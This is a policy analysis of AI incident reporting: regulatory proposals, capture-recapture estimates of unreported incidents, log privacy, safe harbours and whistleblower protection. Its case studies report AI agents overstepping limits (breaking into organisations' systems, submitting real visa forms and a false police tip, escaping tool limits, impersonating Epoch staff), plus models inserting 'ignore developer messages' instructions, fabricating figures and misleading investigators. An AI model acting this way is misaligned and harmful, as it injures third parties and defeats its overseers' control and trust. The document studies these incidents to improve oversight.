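GovAI wants lawmakers to extend the existing duties of frontier developers. Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, to work out which designs suit which purposes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed in 2024 that the US combine several kinds of reporting under one national framework. Matias and Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue that the New York law is wrong about where to look for risk.

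| | What to report | Who reports | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Near misses as well as harm, including in training, testing and internal use | Frontier developers | Independent investigation of serious cases, and follow-up to make sure developers fix the cause |
| Wei and Heim | Depends on the purpose of the system | Everyone likely to know something, perhaps through several systems | Depends on whether the aim is to learn or to hold someone to account |
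| CSET | A standard set of facts, adapted to each sector | Organisations by law, others voluntarily | An independent agency investigates significant incidents |
| Matias and Zhang | Incidents involving risky agents, however much computing power went into training them | Companies along the whole supply chain | Analysis that follows common standards |

GovAI's proposal is the most direct response to the Hugging Face break-in, which it would have made reportable both as a near miss and as an incident during testing. It would also produce more reports, perhaps a great many more. If an agent tries a forbidden network connection 500 times and a firewall stops it each time, each attempt could count as a near miss. Most incidents that Danish hospitals record are harmless, and a regulator with a small staff could easily spend its time on similarly harmless AI reports. The regulator could ask for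 individual reports on severe near misses and only regular totals for the rest.

The proposals also differ on what reporting is for. Wei and Heim argue that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. They suggest separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another through which citizens can prompt an audit. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, similarly separates the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal notice to the government. GovAI wants compulsory reports to be candid as well, and suggests testing safe harbours for companies that report early.

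California shows how hard it is to keep the two purposes apart. Its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). In November he sued the company, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). Even if the lawsuit is justified, the next company to find that its agents have attacked somebody will know that a state that wants its evidence may also sue it.

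Matias and Zhang object that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to the danger of an agent built on it. They would look at how independently the agent works, where people use it and which tools it has. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that AI models small enough to run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't observe what goes wrong. Reports would then have to come from the companies that deploy the model and the people who use it. This is a strong argument, although New York would find it much harder to supervise thousands of deployers than a handful of developers.

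Evidence from aviation gives some support for collecting reports from many sources. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to its database. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also reported. But AI incident reporting probably can't reach 91%, because a bird strike is hard to overlook and most people in aviation would agree on what it is.

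Agreeing on definitions would be a good start. CSET warned that separate state and sector rules would produce data that nobody could combine. Since then, California has defined "critical safety incidents", the EU "serious incidents" and the federal agencies "control incidents". The Hugging Face break-in is classified differently under each definition, so a national total based on all three would mean very little.

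### Counting incidents from logs

Even with common definitions and a reporting duty, a regulator would not know how many incidents went unreported. Hospitals learned how many they had missed only because outside reviewers searched patients' charts. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a chart is the system's logs, which can record what a user asked, what the system answered and which actions an agent took.

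The simplest way to estimate the capture rate, the share of incidents that get reported, is to review a random sample. Suppose a company's chatbot has 2 million conversations in a month, and reviewers read 1% of them (20,000) and find six incidents. The best estimate for the month is then 600 incidents (95% confidence interval about 220 to 1,300). If users reported one of the six, the capture rate is very roughly 17%.

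A random sample would probably miss rare disasters. If there were only two incidents among the 2 million conversations, a sample of 20,000 would miss both about 98% of the time. Reviewers then have to search for warning signs, as hospital reviewers do with triggers such as a blood transfusion. For AI, these signs could include an agent suddenly looking for passwords or a user writing "you deleted the wrong folder". A targeted search finds more incidents but can't be used to estimate the total, because nobody knows how many incidents lacked those signs.

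*Capture–recapture* estimates the total from the overlap between two incomplete searches. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a quarter of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, the second catch probably contains about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works with incidents. Suppose users report 40 incidents in a month, a search of the logs finds 50, and 10 appear in both lists. The search found 10 of the 40 that users reported, or 25%. If it also found 25% of all the others, then its 50 incidents are a quarter of the total:

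total ≈ (40 × 50) ÷ 10 = 200

User reports and the log search together found 80 different incidents (40 + 50 − 10), so they missed about 120 of the estimated 200. Users reported 40, a capture rate of about 20%. Without the log search, the company would have known of only 40 incidents and might have thought that was nearly all of them.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 10 matches. A common method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 130 to 300. The estimate is also sensitive to matching errors. A user may complain only that "the chatbot gave me the wrong dose", without giving a date, and reviewers may fail to connect the complaint with the right conversation. If they recognise only five of the 10 matches, the estimate doubles to 400.

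### When the estimate misleads

Capture–recapture assumes that the two searches are independent and that every incident is about equally easy to find, but neither assumption is likely to be quite true.

The searches are not independent if one guides the other. If reviewers begin with conversations that users complained about, the two lists will overlap too much. With 30 matches instead of 10, the estimate falls to 67, barely more than the 60 incidents the company would then know about. A manager might conclude that few incidents had gone unnoticed. If reviewers instead skip conversations that users have already reported, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

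Differences in how easy incidents are to find cause a problem even when the searches are independent. Suppose there are really 400 incidents, of which 100 are obvious, such as deleted files, and 300 are subtle, such as plausible but wrong advice:

| | Number | Users report | Log search finds | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Subtle | 300 | 10 | 20 | 0.7 |
| Total | 400 | 40 | 50 | 9.7 |

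These results are almost the same as before and again give an estimate of about 200, half the true number. As with Eckhardt and Lee's programs, independence is not enough when some cases are harder than others, and here the overlap is too large. Estimating the obvious and subtle incidents separately would help if the company found enough of each.

Incidents that neither search can find do not affect the estimate, which would be 200 whether there were 50 such cases or 5,000. The patient with the missing allergy would not have reported the note-taker, because she never saw the note. If the hospital deleted the recording, a reviewer reading the note would see nothing wrong.

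Most of these problems make the estimate too low, so it is often best treated as a rough minimum. Missed matches and searches that tend to find different cases make it too high, but a company can look for and correct both. A regulator still learns much more from a company that reports 40 incidents and estimates a total of 200 than from one that reports only the 40.

### Privacy and access to the logs

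People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Patients know that hospital staff read their charts, but someone who asks a chatbot about a lump probably does not expect an incident reviewer to read the conversation. Only the 40 users who filed reports chose to draw attention to what happened, and most of the people whose conversations a reviewer reads will not have had an incident.

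GovAI wants regulators to specify which data frontier developers must preserve, since an investigator can do little once the records are gone. But keeping logs creates a risk even if nobody reviews them, because hackers can steal them and a court may order the company to hand them over.

This objection is much stronger for private conversations than for records of what agents do. Investigators of a break-in mainly need to know which commands the agents ran, which systems they contacted and what they sent to one another, and a test may not involve a user at all. A record of actions is also better evidence than the agent's own account. Matias and Zhang warn that training rewards some models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Requiring companies to keep records of agents' actions for a year and private conversations for a much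 shorter time would preserve much of the most useful evidence.

Software could search conversations first and flag some for people to read. Reviewers would then read fewer users' conversations, but a screening model may miss the same errors as the chatbot it is checking, especially if the same developer made both. Reviewers would still need to read a small random sample of the conversations it didn't flag. Someone outside the company should choose the sample, because a company that counts its own incidents has a reason to find few.

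Removing names from the logs protects users but makes it harder to match their reports to the right conversations. The estimate depends on those matches. A company could give each conversation a random code, attach the code to any report the user files, and delete the link to the user once reviewers have compared the two lists. NASA similarly keeps a pilot's name only as long as its analysts need to ask questions. None of this works when people run a model on their own computers, because the developer has no logs to search.

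## Candour and legal risk when AI companies report incidents

A company that finds an incident in its logs has to decide whom to tell. It can often tell nobody without being penalised, and a frank account may later help someone sue. Lawmakers have dealt with a similar problem in hospitals by protecting the nurse or doctor who reports, but it is less obvious who needs protection when an AI agent goes wrong.

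### Four possible reporters

A nurse who reports her own overdose made the mistake, knows about it and has to fear the consequences. In AI these are often different people, and they risk different things:

| Who might report | What they may know | What they risk |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | What the agent did and how managers responded | Their job, and future work in a small industry |
| An outside tester | What the agent did during the test | Access to models, future contracts, and blame for the tester's own mistakes |
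| A user or victim | What happened to them, but perhaps not that an AI system did it | Usually little |
| The company | Nearly everything, once it looks | Lawsuits, fines and lost customers |

Forbidding companies to dismiss employees who report incidents protects those employees but doesn't reduce the company's risk of being sued, while limiting the company's liability doesn't protect an employee whose managers would rather keep quiet.

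The argument for leniency is also weaker for a company than for a nurse. Felicity's nurses did not choose the prescribing software, whereas an AI developer decides what its agents can access during a test and how closely to watch them. It may also earn more by moving fast. Still, a company often knows about incidents that nobody else could find, and it is less likely to volunteer them if doing so is expensive.

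### Anthropic's visa forms and police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web tool.

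In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, none of which the department processed (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

In another case, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.

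The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). But by Hoefer's account, Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September. That means about ten weeks passed before the company noticed it, and only one or two more before it told the police. Fear of a lawsuit cannot explain the first ten weeks, because nobody yet knew there was anything to report.

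Anthropic describes the report as part of an effort to publish more often about how its models behave. It briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are reasonable grounds, but withholding the names makes it hard for outsiders to check the company's judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

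Anthropic discovered an earlier and more serious incident while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator. In July the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August. These contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

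### Agents on Epoch AI's website

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a small company that evaluates AI agents, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for benchmark answers that did not exist. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how they looked for hidden parts of the site, tried to attack its database and impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice returned to the real one.

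Both organisations published accounts in mid-November, within weeks of the events. Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* identifies three separate events and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch also proposed that evaluators get informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards.

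No law required either organisation to publish. Neely thinks each was candid because it knew the other would publish too. That is plausible, but it depends on the victim being able to recognise an AI attack and having an audience for its account. Epoch studies AI professionally, so it was better placed to recognise an attack than the Philadelphia police, who had a spam entry among their tips.

### OpenAI's disclosure timetable

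OpenAI set deadlines for disclosing incidents after outsiders exposed one it had kept quiet about. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had been writing to outside websites. The researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

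Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. OpenAI had regarded the break-in as a security incident and the wiki posts as more like a research finding. It also said the field had no clear standard for reporting *misalignment*, here meaning model behaviour the developer did not intend. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice that allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But unwanted posts on a nearly abandoned wiki may not be a serious breach, so OpenAI's complaint about the lack of a clear standard has some merit.

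OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September with six incident reports. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide how much investigation it needs. The deadline is six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership.

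The six reports cover behaviour that outsiders would have had little chance of discovering. One model searched public code for other people's access keys, failed to get the data it was looking for and made up earnings figures. Another inserted instructions into its own summaries to ignore developer messages. OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but one incident included an upload to a public file-hosting service the previous October. The upload either went unnoticed for months or falls outside that period.

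The timetable is an improvement, but it allows the most time in cases where an outsider is likely to need the information soonest. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and an incident in Australia shows why it should. Fischer and Presta recount that after the company discovered an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal there, it waited a month before emailing a general government inbox. It later apologised for waiting to complete its own investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

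Faster disclosure is possible. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident that ended on 28 July, and its *Incident Report* was public by 5 August. The report describes agents that acted against real people and organisations during one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute's finding of 19 such cases in 122 attempts at two challenges. AISI probably had less to lose from disclosure than a developer would, because it does not sell AI models and the attacks failed.

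The published cases are a small part of what companies are examining. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Many of these may be trivial, but only the companies can check.

### Lawsuits, subpoenas and dismissals

OpenAI was fairly open about the Hugging Face break-in, publishing a technical report and letting METR investigate. California still sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit was over the safeguards, not the reporting, but an executive deciding how much to publish about the next incident may still worry about legal risk.

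The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios later reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. An agency investigating possible deception has good reason to ask for such documents, but companies may respond by putting less in them.

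A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company worried about this would probably file a vague report rather than none at all. A sentence such as "the agent exceeded its intended scope" might satisfy a reporting duty without helping anyone prevent a repeat.

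Employees face a more personal risk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) says that Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

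These statements do not settle who is right. A company needs to protect some information, such as security flaws it has not yet fixed. But OpenAI's remaining staff have to guess which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe. The dismissals came about three weeks after OpenAI invited every employee to flag incidents. Some employees may now hesitate to do so, even if the company's account is accurate.

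### What safe harbours would change

If governments modelled GovAI's proposed safe harbour on American aviation's, they might waive the fine when a company broke a rule unintentionally and reported the violation within ten days of noticing it.

Such a rule would have been most useful for the wiki posts. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about them for weeks, and a benefit for reporting by a deadline would have given them a reason to report before outsiders did. The rule would have helped much less with the police tip, because most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed it. If the deadline could also be counted from when the company *should* have noticed, as in aviation, a strict regulator might have counted from July, because Anthropic's own model sent the tip. The company would then have had a reason to search its records sooner.

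A safe harbour would have made little difference to Trajectory Labs, which published without one. It also might not have protected OpenAI from action by California. If it excluded harm to other organisations, as the aviation waiver excludes accidents, it would not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Lawmakers could include such cases, but that would reduce the penalties for attacks on someone else's computers.

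### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees because an employer can nearly always offer another reason for a dismissal.

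But the protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed the wiki posts might not qualify. The posts and the false police tip were also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. METR is not a public authority or part of OpenAI, so a report to METR would probably not be protected. The three researchers might have had a stronger claim if they had taken a qualifying concern to the attorney general, though Korbak describes doing an ordinary part of the job, not blowing the whistle.

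The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, so it could help someone at an outside testing company. But it protects reports of unlawful conduct, and much of the behaviour in the 2026 disclosures may not have broken any law.

A better rule would protect staff who tell an approved evaluator about any control incident or near miss, as long as they follow reasonable precautions for sensitive information. The company and the evaluator would have to agree on those precautions in advance. Evaluators need protection too, since a company that dislikes a report can refuse them access to its next model.

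### Reporting to a body that does not punish

The federal guidance of October 2026 gives companies a way to share incidents and near misses with NIST, NSA and CISA. NIST does not fine AI developers, so it could play a role like NASA's in aviation. But voluntary guidance does not give a report legal privilege. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force has also told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. If reports meant for learning reach officials who can punish companies, the companies will write them with those officials in mind.

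A confidential body could have received OpenAI's account of the wiki posts before the company decided whether they were a security incident or a research finding. It could also have warned other developers that agents were using forgotten websites as message boards. It would not have helped the Philadelphia police or the Australian government, who needed to hear from the companies directly.

Incident reports are also harder to anonymise in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have made a particular mistake, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, so an unusual detail may identify one of them. The body could delay publishing details or combine several cases, but other developers would then learn later or learn less.

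### Independent investigation

An outside investigator can find things that a company has missed or would rather leave out. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing records for METR, before METR had read them. If the company had done only its own review, the January incident might still be unknown.

How much an investigator finds depends on the terms of the investigation. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents from training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation process and planned fixes. These limits left METR unable to judge how well OpenAI had handled the incident, though they do not make its findings wrong. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000 (METR, 2026).

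An investigator with legal powers could decide for itself what to examine and ask who knew what, and when. Those powers would have helped most with the wiki posts, where Reuters and OpenAI gave different impressions of why the public heard nothing. The investigator could also have compared the three dismissed researchers' messages with the company's policies. A full investigation of the police tip would probably be excessive, and a regulator could instead ask Anthropic why its monitoring took ten weeks.

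### The case against leniency

Developers profit from the speed that makes some of these incidents more likely, while some of the harm falls on others. Hugging Face was broken into, and agents used the names of Epoch's staff. A safe harbour could leave such victims with only an apology and a report. Developers may have little liability even without one. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US law against hacking requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to get when an agent acts by itself. They conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility for these attacks.

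Leniency can also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. Suppose an incident would cost a company $10 million in penalties if it reported it, and $30 million if it hid the incident and someone found out. If the chance of discovery is 20%, silence has an expected cost of $6 million, so a company that cares only about money will keep quiet. A regulator can change that in two ways:

| | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
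|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $10 million | $6 million | Silence |
| Halve the penalty for reported incidents | $5 million | $6 million | Reporting |
| Raise the chance of discovery to 50% | $10 million | $15 million | Reporting |

Both changes lead the company to report. But the lower penalty cuts the expected cost of an incident from $6 million to $5 million, so the company has slightly less reason to prevent one. Better detection raises the cost to $10 million. Random checks of logs would therefore be better than leniency where they are practical. So would GovAI's proposal for more reliable ways to attribute an agent to its developer, which could have helped the wiki's owner work out who was writing the posts. Leniency makes more sense for incidents that even a good audit would probably miss.

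One reply to the case against leniency is to protect the report but not the conduct it describes, as the American and Danish hospital laws do. Hugging Face could then still sue over the break-in and demand the agents' logs, but it could not use OpenAI's confidential analysis as evidence. Companies would have some reason to fear reporting, because a regulator could learn from a report which logs to request, even if no court ever saw it.

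A safe harbour could protect only early and complete reports. "Early" is fairly easy to define, but a company may not know whether its report is complete. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in July without knowing about a fourth. Under such a rule, it could have lost its protection by publishing quickly. A fairer rule would require an honest first report and prompt corrections, and would withdraw the protection if the company knowingly left something out.
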